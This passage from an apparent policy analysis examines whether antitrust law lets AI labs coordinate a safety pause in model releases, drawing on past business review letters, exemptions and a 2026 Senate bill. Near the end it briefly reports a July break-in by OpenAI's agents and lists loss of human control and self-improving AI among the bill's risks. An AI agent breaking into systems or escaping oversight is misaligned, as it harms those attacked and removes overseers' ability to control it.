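In October 2014 the division cleared a similar plan by CyberPoint, a security company that wanted to run a platform called TruSTAR. Members would submit technical reports on attacks and discuss fixes, anonymously if they chose. Each first had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information. The division concluded that the platform was unlikely to help members coordinate prices or other competitive decisions. Anonymity would be difficult to preserve among four or five AI labs, since a description of a new model's behavior could identify its maker. It would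 also defeat the purpose of a pause, because each lab would need evidence about specific rivals.

By then the EPRI letter had become the basis for more general guidance. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission cited it in a policy statement assuring companies that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. The agencies distinguished this technical information from prices, output and business plans. Congress passed its exemption for cybersecurity information in 2015. A letter can therefore be a first step toward stronger protection, but in this case the process took fifteen years, and the protection never covered an agreement on what companies would sell.

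The division has also let competitors pool information about intermediaries they had dropped. A compliance company called ECO proposed a database in which money transmitters (businesses that send payments for people) would record whether and why they had terminated their agents. Laws against money laundering require transmitters to check whether a prospective agent is a risk. The Department of Justice concluded that the database was unlikely to harm competition and might help transmitters comply. Labs could cite this letter to justify warning one another about users who had tried to build weapons with their models, although those users would be customers rather than agents. Such warnings would address some of the misuse that a pause is meant to prevent, without delaying any release.

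### Antibody makers that planned to produce more

In July 2020 Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK asked the Justice Department whether they could exchange information about manufacturing monoclonal antibodies, proteins that can target a virus. Each was developing its own possible COVID-19 treatment. Few factories in the world could make antibodies on an industrial scale, and adapting one to a new antibody could take months. The companies wanted to find suitable factories before they knew whose treatment would work.

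One estimate put demand for a COVID-19 antibody at 25 million doses or more, compared with about 53 million doses of all antibody drugs sold in the United States in 2019. No company could have met that demand alone. The companies therefore planned to tell one another what capacity they could make available, what equipment it used, and where they could get raw materials.

Antitrust officials usually worry when rivals discuss capacity, because a cartel needs that information to restrict supply. Makan Delrahim, then head of the Antitrust Division, accepted the exchange in *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK* (2020) because he expected it to increase the supply of a needed treatment. He added that he would be concerned if the companies jointly moved capacity away from other antibody drugs to reduce output or raise prices.

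The companies also agreed to share only the capacity that each had independently decided to offer, and only for as long as the pandemic required. They would not discuss prices, production costs, sales strategies or research plans. Each would choose its own customers and decide for itself whether to invest in more capacity. Delrahim noted that they were not collaborating on research and so still had a reason to compete to develop the best treatment.

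Labs could copy most of these safeguards in a pause by setting an end date, keeping prices out of the discussion and letting each company run its own research. But the safeguards applied to an exchange meant to bring more treatments to market sooner. Adopting them would not by itself make a plan with the opposite purpose acceptable.

The letter is a better precedent for sharing testing resources. If a shortage of secure computers or qualified testers was delaying releases, labs could plausibly argue that pooling them would bring safe models to customers sooner. They also might not need a government partner. The World Law Group (2020) noted that the antibody plan involved no direct collaboration with the government, unlike the plans in the first two pandemic letters.

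### Pork producers that destroyed their own hogs

The pork case looks more like a pause at first, because competing farmers were removing products from the supply chain. When COVID-19 closed or slowed meatpacking plants in the spring of 2020, farmers had nowhere to send hogs raised for slaughter. Hogs that grow too heavy don't fit the plants' equipment, so nobody buys them. Keeping the hogs was expensive and left no room for younger animals. Many farmers planned to kill them but lacked the equipment to do it humanely in large numbers.

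The National Pork Producers Council, the hog farmers' trade association, asked whether it could help the Department of Agriculture organize the killing of hogs and advise farmers on methods. In *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure*, Delrahim (2020) replied that the Antitrust Division had no present intention to challenge the plan. He applied a test from earlier pandemic letters, under which the Division would not challenge pandemic-related conduct if it was compelled by an agreement with a federal agency or by a clearly defined federal policy, and a federal agency supervised it.

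A pause could in theory meet both conditions if each lab agreed with a federal agency to hold back its model until the agency had finished testing it. But most pauses would lack three other facts from the pork case.

First, the farmers were killing hogs they could not sell, and Delrahim understood that the program would kill no more of them than the plant closures had left without buyers. A pause in AI releases would hold back finished frontier models that have plenty of buyers.

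Second, each farmer decided alone how many hogs to kill, and none had to promise a competitor a specific reduction. The government told farmers where to take the animals, and the association advised on how to kill them. Delrahim noted twice that farmers decided the number themselves, even though the government was supervising the program, so supervision alone probably would not have led him to accept a joint decision about quantity.

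Third, the association planned to pass on only advice and information that was not competitively sensitive. Delrahim warned that he would have serious concerns if meat processors or others in the industry used their coordination to restrict output, which is close to what AI developers would be doing in a release pause.

He also quoted an earlier pandemic letter, to distributors of protective equipment, to support the point that a company's bilateral communication with a federal agency should not raise antitrust concerns. Labs could each tell an agency when they planned to release a model and what their tests had found, and the agency could then ask any of them to wait. Rivals would not be exchanging plans, as long as the agency did not relay one lab's plans to the others.

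### What the division has refused

Outright refusals are rare in the statistics. The division closed 120 requests across the 1999–2008 and 2010–2019 periods. It denied one and declined to answer ten, and applicants withdrew another 40. The table's only other denial was in fiscal year 2021, and the statistics do not identify the company or the reason.

The proportion of requests granted is a poor guide to a lab's chances. Some applicants probably withdraw before officials answer because they realize that the officials are unsympathetic. The public may never learn of these requests, because the regulation requires publication only when the division acts on a request. Companies also tend to ask about plans that their lawyers already think are defensible.

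The division's best-known refusal to state its intentions came in March 2013 and concerned Intellectual Property Exchange International (IPXI), which wanted to run a market where companies could buy standardized licenses to use patents. The division saw possible benefits, such as cheaper and more transparent licensing, but also risks to competition. It declined largely because the business model was so new that the division could not predict how the exchange would work in practice. IPXI opened the exchange anyway and closed it in 2015.

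A release pause would be at least as unfamiliar. Courts sometimes decline to condemn an arrangement automatically because they have little experience with it, but the division may decline to approve one for the same reason. Labs might spend months on a request, publish the details of their plan and get no answer on whether they could go ahead. They would still be free to proceed, as IPXI was, but any later plaintiff could point out that they had asked for reassurance and not received it.

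### How the division changed its position on IEEE

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sets technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Some standards require patented technology, so IEEE asks the patents' owners to license them on reasonable terms. The changes it planned to this policy in 2015 would, among other things, make it harder for owners to get court orders against companies using their patents.

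On February 2, 2015, the division said it had no present intention to challenge IEEE's new policy. IEEE adopted the policy shortly afterward, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The letter did not commit officials to keep approving of the policy, and they stopped doing so after a change of administration.

In September 2020 Delrahim took what he called the "extraordinary step" of supplementing the 2015 letter. The Department of Justice said that the letter's analysis was out of date and that people had wrongly cited it as an endorsement of IEEE's policy. It feared that relying on the letter could harm competition and discourage innovation. According to O'Melveny's *DOJ Issues Letter Encouraging IEEE to Change Policy on Standard Essential Patents* (2020), the department urged IEEE to consider making injunctions easier to get. By then IEEE had used the policy for more than five years.

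The next administration changed course again in 2021, when the division moved the supplement from the business review section of its website to the advocacy section and told Law360 (2021) that the supplement should not count as part of the original review. The division may since have moved back toward the supplement's position. *The DOJ 2020 Business Review Letter to IEEE* (Kallay, 2020), a paper on the supplement, was subtitled "Balance Restored." In 2026 Kallay announced the return of business reviews in a speech that defended patent owners' right to seek court orders.

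The IEEE case is evidence that the department can withdraw its support, but it does not show that applicants end up in court, since the department does not appear to have sued IEEE. The IEEE policy was also permanent, whereas a three-month pause would probably end before a new administration could reconsider it.

The labs' legal exposure would outlast the pause. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for antitrust damages, and federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges. If labs paused in 2027 with a favorable letter, the administration that takes office in January 2029 could still investigate. The labs would then rely heavily on the division's record of not prosecuting applicants who disclosed everything, and they would need to have kept to the exact plan they submitted.

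Changes in general guidance can also weaken old letters as precedents. Delrahim relied heavily on the 2000 guidelines on competitor collaboration when he approved the antibody exchange, and he referred the pork producers to them for further advice. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in 2024. Labs could still cite both letters, but the current division might reason differently.

### Which parts of a pause resemble conduct already cleared

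The letters give labs useful support for much of the work around a pause, but that support weakens as the plan moves from sharing safety information to deciding when to sell.

| Part of a pause | Closest precedent | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing attack methods and fixes | EPRI and CyberPoint | Results from unreleased models may reveal business plans |
| Developing common tests | EPRI | Each EPRI member chose its own acceptable level of risk |
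| Pooling testers or secure computers | Antibody makers | The antibody exchange was meant to increase supply |
| Telling an agency about planned releases | Protective equipment distributors | None, if each lab deals with the agency separately |
| Holding a model at an agency's direction | Pork producers | The hogs had no buyers, and each farmer chose how many to kill |
| Promising rivals to wait | None | |

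The most important condition in these letters is that each company keeps making its own competitive decisions. Energy companies chose their own equipment, drug companies chose their own customers, and farmers chose how many hogs to slaughter. Labs could meet this condition if they shared test results and then decided separately whether to release a model, but not if they agreed that no one would release until everyone was satisfied. The carmakers' 1955 agreement failed in the same way because it required unanimous consent.

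No letter discussed here approves an agreement among rivals to keep a finished, sellable product off the market. A less prominent letter might, since the division issued more than 150 between 1991 and 2021. Such an approval would be hard to reconcile with Delrahim's warnings about reducing output, which he gave during an emergency that had already killed tens of thousands of Americans.

The division has occasionally accepted a large loss of rivalry. In January 2013, Morrison Foerster recounts, it cleared a joint venture between a fuel company and an aviation company that would leave a Connecticut airport with a single provider of flight support services. The division did not expect the venture to have anticompetitive effects. Labs could cite this to show that the division considers likely effects as well as the number of competitors. But the airport's customers could still buy flight support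 from the venture, while a lab's customers could not get the new model until the pause ended.

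## Other antitrust protections and how much cooperation followed

Congress has relaxed antitrust law several times so that competitors could cooperate for a public purpose, but often little cooperation followed. Television networks left one exemption unused for two of its three years, and drug companies seem to have barely used another. Protection worked best for exporters and shipping companies, which already stood to make money by cooperating.

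Suppose, for example, that a company would gain $10 million by cooperating with its rivals but stays out because it puts the legal risk at $15 million. Filing for antitrust protection would cost it $2 million in legal fees and disclosed secrets but cut the legal risk to $4 million. The company would now join, because its gain exceeds the combined $6 million in costs and remaining risk. The protection changes the decision only if the gain is between $6 million and $15 million. Below that range, the company would stay out even with protection, and above it, the company would cooperate without protection.

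A protection can therefore fail for four reasons. Fear of antitrust liability may not have been the main obstacle to cooperation, because cooperation was worth too little or because companies were willing to take the risk anyway. The protection may be too narrow to reduce the risk much. Filing may cost too much. Or the agency may not respond in time, leaving the risk unchanged.

| Protection | What it covered | What companies had to do | Known use |
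| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television Program Improvement Act, 1990–1993 | Voluntary guidelines on violence | Nothing to file | Major networks, after two years; about 150 independent stations |
| Export certificates, since 1982 | Specified export activities | Apply to the Commerce Department | 57 certificates in the first three years; over 2,000 companies to date |
| Pandemic countermeasure exemption, 2006 | Agreements on drugs, vaccines and similar products | Meet under government supervision and get each agreement approved | Little sign of any |
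| Defense Production Act, section 708, since 1950 | Agreements sponsored by the government | Join and follow the agreement | Dozens of shipping companies; medical suppliers from 2020 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Sharing information about cyber threats | Nothing to file | Unknown between companies; falling on the government's system from 2020 to 2022 |
| European notification, 1962–2004 | Restrictive agreements with offsetting benefits | File the agreement | More than 37,000 filings pending by 1967 |
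| Financial-aid exemption, 1994–2022 | Common rules for assessing students' need | Admit students regardless of need | 28 universities by 2006 |

### Television networks that waited two years

In the 1980s Senator Paul Simon of Illinois asked the television industry to limit violence. Schlegel (1993) recounts in *The Television Violence Act of 1990* that industry representatives told Simon the antitrust laws prevented them from agreeing on standards. Simon responded with a series of bills to remove that obstacle. AI labs have raised a similar concern. Felstead notes that in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits.

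For three years from December 1, 1990, Simon's act let broadcasters and cable companies meet and agree on voluntary guidelines without anyone's approval. The exemption did not cover boycotts, according to Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), so the networks could not enforce their guidelines by jointly refusing to deal with a producer who ignored them. The act also gave the government no power to enforce the guidelines.

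The networks' slow response suggests that legal fear was not the main obstacle. According to Schlegel, they first met in December 1992, two years into the exemption and under pressure from Simon. They then issued 15 guidelines, which banned scenes that glamorized violence or used it to shock the audience.

The next spring the networks broadcast *Ambush in Waco*, *Murder in the Heartland* and *When Love Kills* during a "sweeps" month, when ratings help set local advertising prices. The UCLA Center for Communication Policy (1997) said some of that month's television movies contained graphic murder scenes.

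Schlegel attributes the slow response mainly to money. Violence attracted viewers, so a network that cut back alone could lose them to its rivals. The networks had also said that the act was unnecessary because they had their own standards departments, but their guidelines did not define violence, and each network interpreted them for itself. The networks' commercial incentive resembles the one in the first version of the AI payoff example, in which a lab gains by releasing early whatever its rival does, and making the agreement legal would not remove that gain.

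The networks moved faster when Congress threatened them. In June 1993 they agreed to broadcast parental warnings, which the Los Angeles Times' *4 Networks Agree to TV Violence Warnings* (1993) described as an effort to head off a movie-style rating system. In August Simon gave the industry 60 days to show progress or face legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Industry Warned* (1993). By late January 1994 the broadcast and major cable networks had endorsed independent monitoring. An aide said Simon would oppose further legislation once the monitoring was in place, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Networks endorse 'violence monitor,' apparently dodging federal regulation* (1994).

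The networks made their most demanding commitment after the exemption expired in December 1993. They hired the UCLA Center for Communication Policy to monitor broadcast television and gave up any control over its findings. The center later wrote that the monitoring probably would not have happened without the fear of legislation. It found some improvement by 1996, including in series and in films shown on television, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how much the agreements contributed.

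Even the threat of legislation did not get every television network to cooperate. In 1997 most of the industry agreed to add labels for sex, violence and language to its age ratings. In return, key members of Congress promised three years without new legislation on television content. NBC refused to use the labels, although one congressman hinted that its affiliates' licenses might be at risk. If one lab similarly refused to join a pause, the others might not keep waiting.

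The networks' legal concerns had some basis. In 1974, at the urging of the Federal Communications Commission's chairman, they had adopted a policy of showing family-friendly programs in the first hour of prime time. A federal judge ruled against the policy in 1976, though an appeals court later vacated the ruling. In 1982 another court held that a National Association of Broadcasters rule was illegal per se. The rule banned commercials shorter than a minute from promoting more than one product, and the government argued that such limits raised advertising prices by restricting the supply of airtime.

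Independent stations made more use of the exemption. Their trade association, which had about 100 members according to the Department of Justice (1994), issued guidelines and model warnings in June 1993. By November it reported that all its members and 53 other stations had adopted them or had similar policies of their own, so some of these stations may not have changed anything. But the association told the Department that stations were rescheduling programs, and that it feared the end of the exemption would interfere with this.

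The association asked for a business review letter and got a favorable one ten weeks later. The Department of Justice's *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994) concluded that neither the stations' past work nor their plans warranted antitrust concern, so the stations had apparently needed reassurance more than an exemption.

The letter gives AI labs some support for arguing that safety can increase demand. It compares the guidelines to reasonable safety standards, which reduce customers' risk and so make them more willing to buy. But it distinguishes the guidelines from the advertising rules in the 1982 case, which the government had attacked as limits on supply, and a release pause is closer to those rules.

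### Exporters that had little to fear, and some that benefited

The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 was meant to help small and medium-sized American companies sell abroad together. A company can ask the Commerce Department to certify specific export activities, and the Justice Department must agree. Certified activities are presumed lawful. Private plaintiffs can still sue within two years for an injunction and their actual losses, but a certificate holder that wins can recover its legal costs.

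This protection is stronger than an NCRPA filing's, and it covers conduct that would ordinarily be illegal among competitors. One certificate let four makers of caustic soda and chlorine jointly set export prices and divide foreign markets. But the government grants a certificate only if the activity will not substantially reduce competition in the United States or unreasonably affect prices there. An AI pause would withhold models from American customers, so it would probably fail a similar test.

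GAO's *Export Promotion* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 57 certificates by October 1985, covering 230 companies and individuals. No application had been denied, though companies had withdrawn many. The Commerce Department had a 17-person office to promote export trading companies and had taken part in 49 conferences around the country, so ignorance of the law can explain only part of the low uptake.

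The auditors concluded that antitrust law may have been less of a barrier than Congress thought. Most of the companies that withdrew incomplete applications had no antitrust problem, because they did not handle competing products or want to fix export prices. The head of a federation of 800 or more small exporters said most had market shares too small for antitrust to be a concern.

To file, companies also had to give confidential business information to two government departments, and they wanted to know that the benefits justified doing so. Another part of the same act limited how far antitrust law applied to exports, and companies could rely on it without filing. As with the NCRPA's automatic benefits, nobody can count how many did.

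Of the 23 certificate holders that GAO contacted, 19 said they had antitrust concerns. More than half of those who answered also reported other benefits, such as publicity and credibility, and one official called the certificate a "seal of approval." But only 2 of the 13 that gave a clear answer said they had traded as much as they expected. The strong dollar had made American goods expensive, a problem the certificate did not address.

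The program grew, and the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs it, now reports exports of more than $20 billion a year by certificate holders. That total includes sales the companies might have made anyway. The Department of Commerce's *Data on Total U.S. Exports and U.S. Exports Directly Attributable to Certificates* reported $10 billion to $14 billion a year for 2001 through 2004 and said it was virtually impossible to tell how much of this the certificates had caused.

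The best evidence that the certificates helped comes from import quotas. Foreign governments sometimes admit a fixed amount of an American product at a reduced tariff, and American exporters may need to divide that amount among themselves. Dividing a market with competitors is ordinarily illegal per se. In the mid-2000s, exporters used certificates to administer quotas for rice sold to the European Union, corn syrup sold to Mexico, and chicken sold to Central America and the Dominican Republic. The Mexican quota alone was 250,000 metric tons. The Department of Commerce warned that ending the certificate program would jeopardize these duty savings.

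The department had an interest in saying so, since it was defending its program before a federal commission reviewing antitrust law. Still, the claim is plausible. The exporters knew what they would gain by cooperating, and the certificate covered the agreement that could get them sued. Labs considering a pause would have the same legal problem, but they would give up sales by cooperating.

### Emergency agreements that needed a government sponsor

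In December 2006 Congress passed a limited antitrust exemption for companies developing drugs, vaccines and other products for pandemics and biological attacks. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services leads a meeting of the companies, and officials keep a full transcript. Taking part in the meeting does not violate antitrust law. But to carry out an agreement, the companies must submit it in writing and explain why they need to cooperate. The Attorney General, working with the chair of the FTC, then has 15 business days to decide whether to exempt it, and can extend that deadline.

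An approved exemption comes up for renewal after three years, according to LegalFix's *§ 247d–7f. Collaboration and Coordination*. On paper this is attractive for a pause because it gives companies immunity and a deadline for the government's answer, neither of which a business review letter provides.

There is little public sign that anyone has used it to get an agreement exempted. The statute, as CustomsMobile reprints it, requires regular reports to Congress on its use, so an exemption would probably have left some record. The antibody makers' 2020 plan to share factory information seems close to what Congress had in mind, but the companies asked for a business review letter instead. The letter protected them less, but it did not require a government-led meeting beforehand. The burden and delay of the exemption process probably mattered more to them than the strength of the protection.

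Section 708 of the Defense Production Act similarly lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, which now includes preparing for emergencies. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials chair the companies' meetings and keep records of them. A participant that is later sued or prosecuted has a defense, but it must prove that it kept to the agreement.

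The government was slow to put this into practice during the pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not publish a five-year agreement on medical supplies until August 17. The first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, followed in December. By then distributors had been working with the government for eight months under a business review letter. Little public evidence shows what the agreement itself achieved. A three-month AI pause could easily end before a new agreement of this kind took effect.

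Section 708 has worked better when the government prepared an agreement in advance and gave companies a commercial reason to join. Since 1997, dozens of American shipping companies have joined an agreement, sponsored by the Maritime Administration, to provide vessels to the military in a crisis. In return, they get priority for the Defense Department's peacetime cargo. Legal protection lets them plan their capacity together, but the cargo is an obvious reason to join.

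### Cybersecurity companies and a law that keeps expiring

Fear of antitrust liability seems to have been an obstacle to sharing information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the FTC issued their 2014 policy statement because some companies' lawyers had warned that sharing carried antitrust risk. Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information, or helping one another, for cybersecurity purposes.

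Companies did not have to file anything to use the act, and unlike the agencies' statement, it protected them from private suits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the act made the law much clearer, though it may not have changed much about what was legal. The article calls for a similar law for AI. It describes antitrust fear as a central obstacle to cooperation among labs, but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

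The act also supported a government system, Automated Indicator Sharing, which shares technical signs of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that participation had declined and the number of indicators shared had fallen 93 percent from 2020 to 2022. One reason was that a major federal contributor stopped sharing because of security concerns. The agency running the system also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

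The antitrust protection did not change during those two years, so it cannot explain the decline. But the figures are weak evidence of whether the exemption worked, because they measure traffic on one government system. The antitrust clause protects companies that share directly with one another, and nobody counts those exchanges. Many of them also began before the act, since banks set up a group to share threat information in 1999 and energy companies got their business review letter in 2000. The act probably made some lawyers more comfortable with cooperation that was already common.

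Companies have a good reason to share information about cyberattacks. A warning from one bank can help another stop the same attack, and banks do not mainly compete on their knowledge of malicious internet addresses. AI labs have a similar reason to tell one another about jailbreaks, but less reason to give up a head start in releasing a model.

The protection has also been unreliable. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and companies went without it for six weeks during a government shutdown. Congress restored it in November, but only until January 30, 2026, and then extended it to September 30, 2026. Felstead considers legislation the most durable way to protect AI safety cooperation, though he expects congressional gridlock to make it hard to pass. The cybersecurity act's history suggests that such a law can also be hard to keep in force after it passes.

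### The European system that received too many filings

European companies had a much stronger reason to notify regulators than American research ventures do. The European Community's founding treaty prohibited agreements that restricted competition but allowed exemptions for those with enough offsetting benefits. Regulation 17 of 1962 gave the European Commission the sole power to grant these exemptions, and a company generally had to notify the Commission of its agreement to get one. The Commission ordinarily could not fine a company for notified conduct that took place while a decision was pending.

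So many companies responded that by 1967 the Commission had more than 37,000 cases waiting. It usually issued no more than a few dozen formal decisions a year, and at 30 a year it would have needed over 1,200 years to clear them. So it exempted whole categories of agreements, beginning with common distribution contracts, and settled most other cases with "comfort letters." These told companies that the Commission saw no reason to act, but they did not bind national courts, so they gave about as much protection as a business review letter.

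Notification revealed few harmful agreements. In a 1999 white paper, the European Commission counted only nine decisions in 35 years that had prohibited a notified agreement no one had complained about. Companies with a secret cartel had no reason to notify it. The Commission concluded that the system kept its staff from pursuing more serious cases, and from May 2004 companies had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualified for exemption.

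The agency could not respond in this case, but its slowness did not hurt every applicant, because notified companies kept their protection from fines while they waited. Under such a rule, a lab could notify the agency of a three-month pause and finish the pause before getting an answer. The NCRPA's damages protection similarly begins within about 30 days, whether or not officials approve. A business review letter, by contrast, gives no protection until it arrives. For a short pause, when the protection starts may matter more than how long the agency takes to decide.

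There are so few AI labs that American officials are unlikely to receive many filings. The problem would be a lack of expertise, since even one request might require officials to judge how dangerous an unreleased model is.

### Universities that had to meet a condition

Until 1991 the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met each spring to agree on how much financial aid to offer students whom more than one of them had admitted. They said this kept them from bidding for the most sought-after applicants, so they could spend their limited funds on students who needed help. The Justice Department sued them for price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost. In 1993 an appeals court ordered a fuller review, partly because the agreement might have given poorer students more choice of where to study.

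Congress then passed an exemption in 1994. Universities could agree to award aid only on the basis of need and could use common principles for measuring need, but they could not agree on what to offer a particular student. Every participating university had to admit all its students "need-blind", meaning without considering whether they could pay.

The exemption attracted a stable set of users. By 2006, 28 universities had joined a group to develop a common method of assessing need, and most had adopted it, according to a report that year by Congress's auditors. The auditors found no significant effect on what students paid or on whether they enrolled. The universities clearly wanted to cooperate, and the exemption let them do so openly after a lawsuit had stopped them. It is one of the better examples of a protection that changed what competitors did.

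The condition became a problem in January 2022, when former students sued 16 leading universities. They soon added another. They alleged that some of the universities favored the children of wealthy donors or considered applicants' finances when admitting students from waiting lists. The plaintiffs argued that such universities were not need-blind, and that the whole group had lost its protection because the exemption required every member to qualify.

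That August a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Congress let the exemption expire at the end of September, and the group disbanded soon afterward. By the end of 2024 twelve universities had agreed to pay about $320 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing, while the others were still contesting the claims. Because the plaintiffs sought treble damages, even universities confident they had followed the rules had a strong reason to settle.

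The protection was narrow because each university's coverage depended on how its partners ran their admissions offices, which it could not easily check. This might not have worried the universities when they joined. Labs could face the same difficulty if Congress protected a pause only when every participant was acting for safety reasons. One lab's internal email about gaining time to catch up with a rival could put all of them at risk of treble damages, years after the models involved had become obsolete.

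## What the labs and the government did in 2026, and whether a lab would file

During 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so they could slow down together, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea. The companies could already file under the NCRPA or ask for a business review letter, but neither would help labs much if they wanted to pause. By the rough estimate below, a filing would probably cut the expected damages from a pause by less than a tenth, and it could raise them if it helped plaintiffs prove an agreement existed.

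### Comments on new guidance

In February the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines on competitor collaboration that they had withdrawn in 2024. Just Security names RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Abbott among those who urged the agencies to address AI. All are think tanks, advocacy groups or people who work for them. None is an AI lab, though the list may be incomplete.

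In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. But by August 4, when Just Security published its article, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

Guidance about distillation could matter for a release pause. If several American labs have comparable models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one of them, so an American lab gains little by restricting access to its model alone. Just Security suggests that the labs might have to limit early access together, and acknowledges that this could look like an output restriction. Such a joint limit would be a partial release pause with a national security rationale, which this administration might accept more readily than a rationale based on general worry about AI.

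### A bill that would protect notified pauses

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a notification safe harbor for pauses on July 23. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI if they first sent written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The companies would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the restriction.

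A qualifying agreement would not violate the antitrust laws, so customers could not collect even their actual losses. The protection would also cover development pauses, which the NCRPA excludes.

The delay would have to address at least one of six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons
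- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorized access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

The list covers most of the reasons labs have given for slowing down, but the condition on motive is harder to meet. A lab relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of its conduct serving any other purpose. Most pauses would help some participant commercially, since a lab with a weaker model would gain time to catch up and every lab would spend less on racing. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial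 advantage." He was explaining why labs might accept it, but a plaintiff could quote the phrase as evidence of a commercial purpose.

The bill requires each lab to prove its own good faith, so the other labs might keep their protection even if one had bad motives. Universities had no such assurance under their financial-aid exemption.

The department could not release the notice to the public and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Labs would give up much less secrecy than in a business review. The bill does not expressly bar subscribers who sue from getting the same information from the labs themselves.

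Even a lab that proved its defense could face an injunction if the Attorney General showed that the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. An Attorney General who thought a pause would let China catch up could make that argument.

*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price fixing, market division and boycotts as things that stay illegal. In the bill itself, that list applies only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on delays. A pause agreement that punished a defector by shutting it out of joint tests might therefore be more likely to qualify for protection than the summary suggests, though a court could still find that the punishment had a purpose besides safety.

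The bill grew out of attempts to amend the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted a version in June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have protected labs much less:

| | Latta's amendment, June | Schiff–Banks bill, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing to a delay |
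| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| When labs lose protection | If either agency determines that they acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | If they cannot prove their defense; also, for injunctions, if the Attorney General shows that the delay would probably increase the risks |

Under the June text, the exemption might have covered labs' discussions but not their promise to wait. An agency that disliked the pause could also have ended the protection on its own.

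Schiff and Banks offered a similar amendment in the Senate on July 13. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table (Congressional Record, 2026), the usual status of an amendment not yet called up for a vote. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Her title describes only an attempt, which suggests that the provision did not last. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so Congress could still add or drop provisions.

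AIP's tracking page for the separate bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version but no action after its introduction.

The bill's supporters mostly wanted it for reasons other than a pause. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, the two senators talked about Chinese theft of American technology, and neither mentioned delaying a model. Google was the only frontier lab among the 14 endorsers, and its spokesman praised the bill for letting companies share threat intelligence and work on standards. If the bill had to be narrowed to pass, the clause on delays would probably be the easiest to remove.

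### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors, and because the July break-in by OpenAI's agents had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time well.

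Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes his request as a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, which governments would have to permit but would not need to join.

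Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier, and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right." In *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Parekh (2026) adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed by that night, and counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the labs train on, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

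The executives endorsed a goal, but the only specific promise Constantin reports from a rival is Altman's promise about evaluators, which doesn't restrict anyone's output. A release pause would need at least a length and a way to decide which models it covered, and the replies Constantin quotes contain neither.

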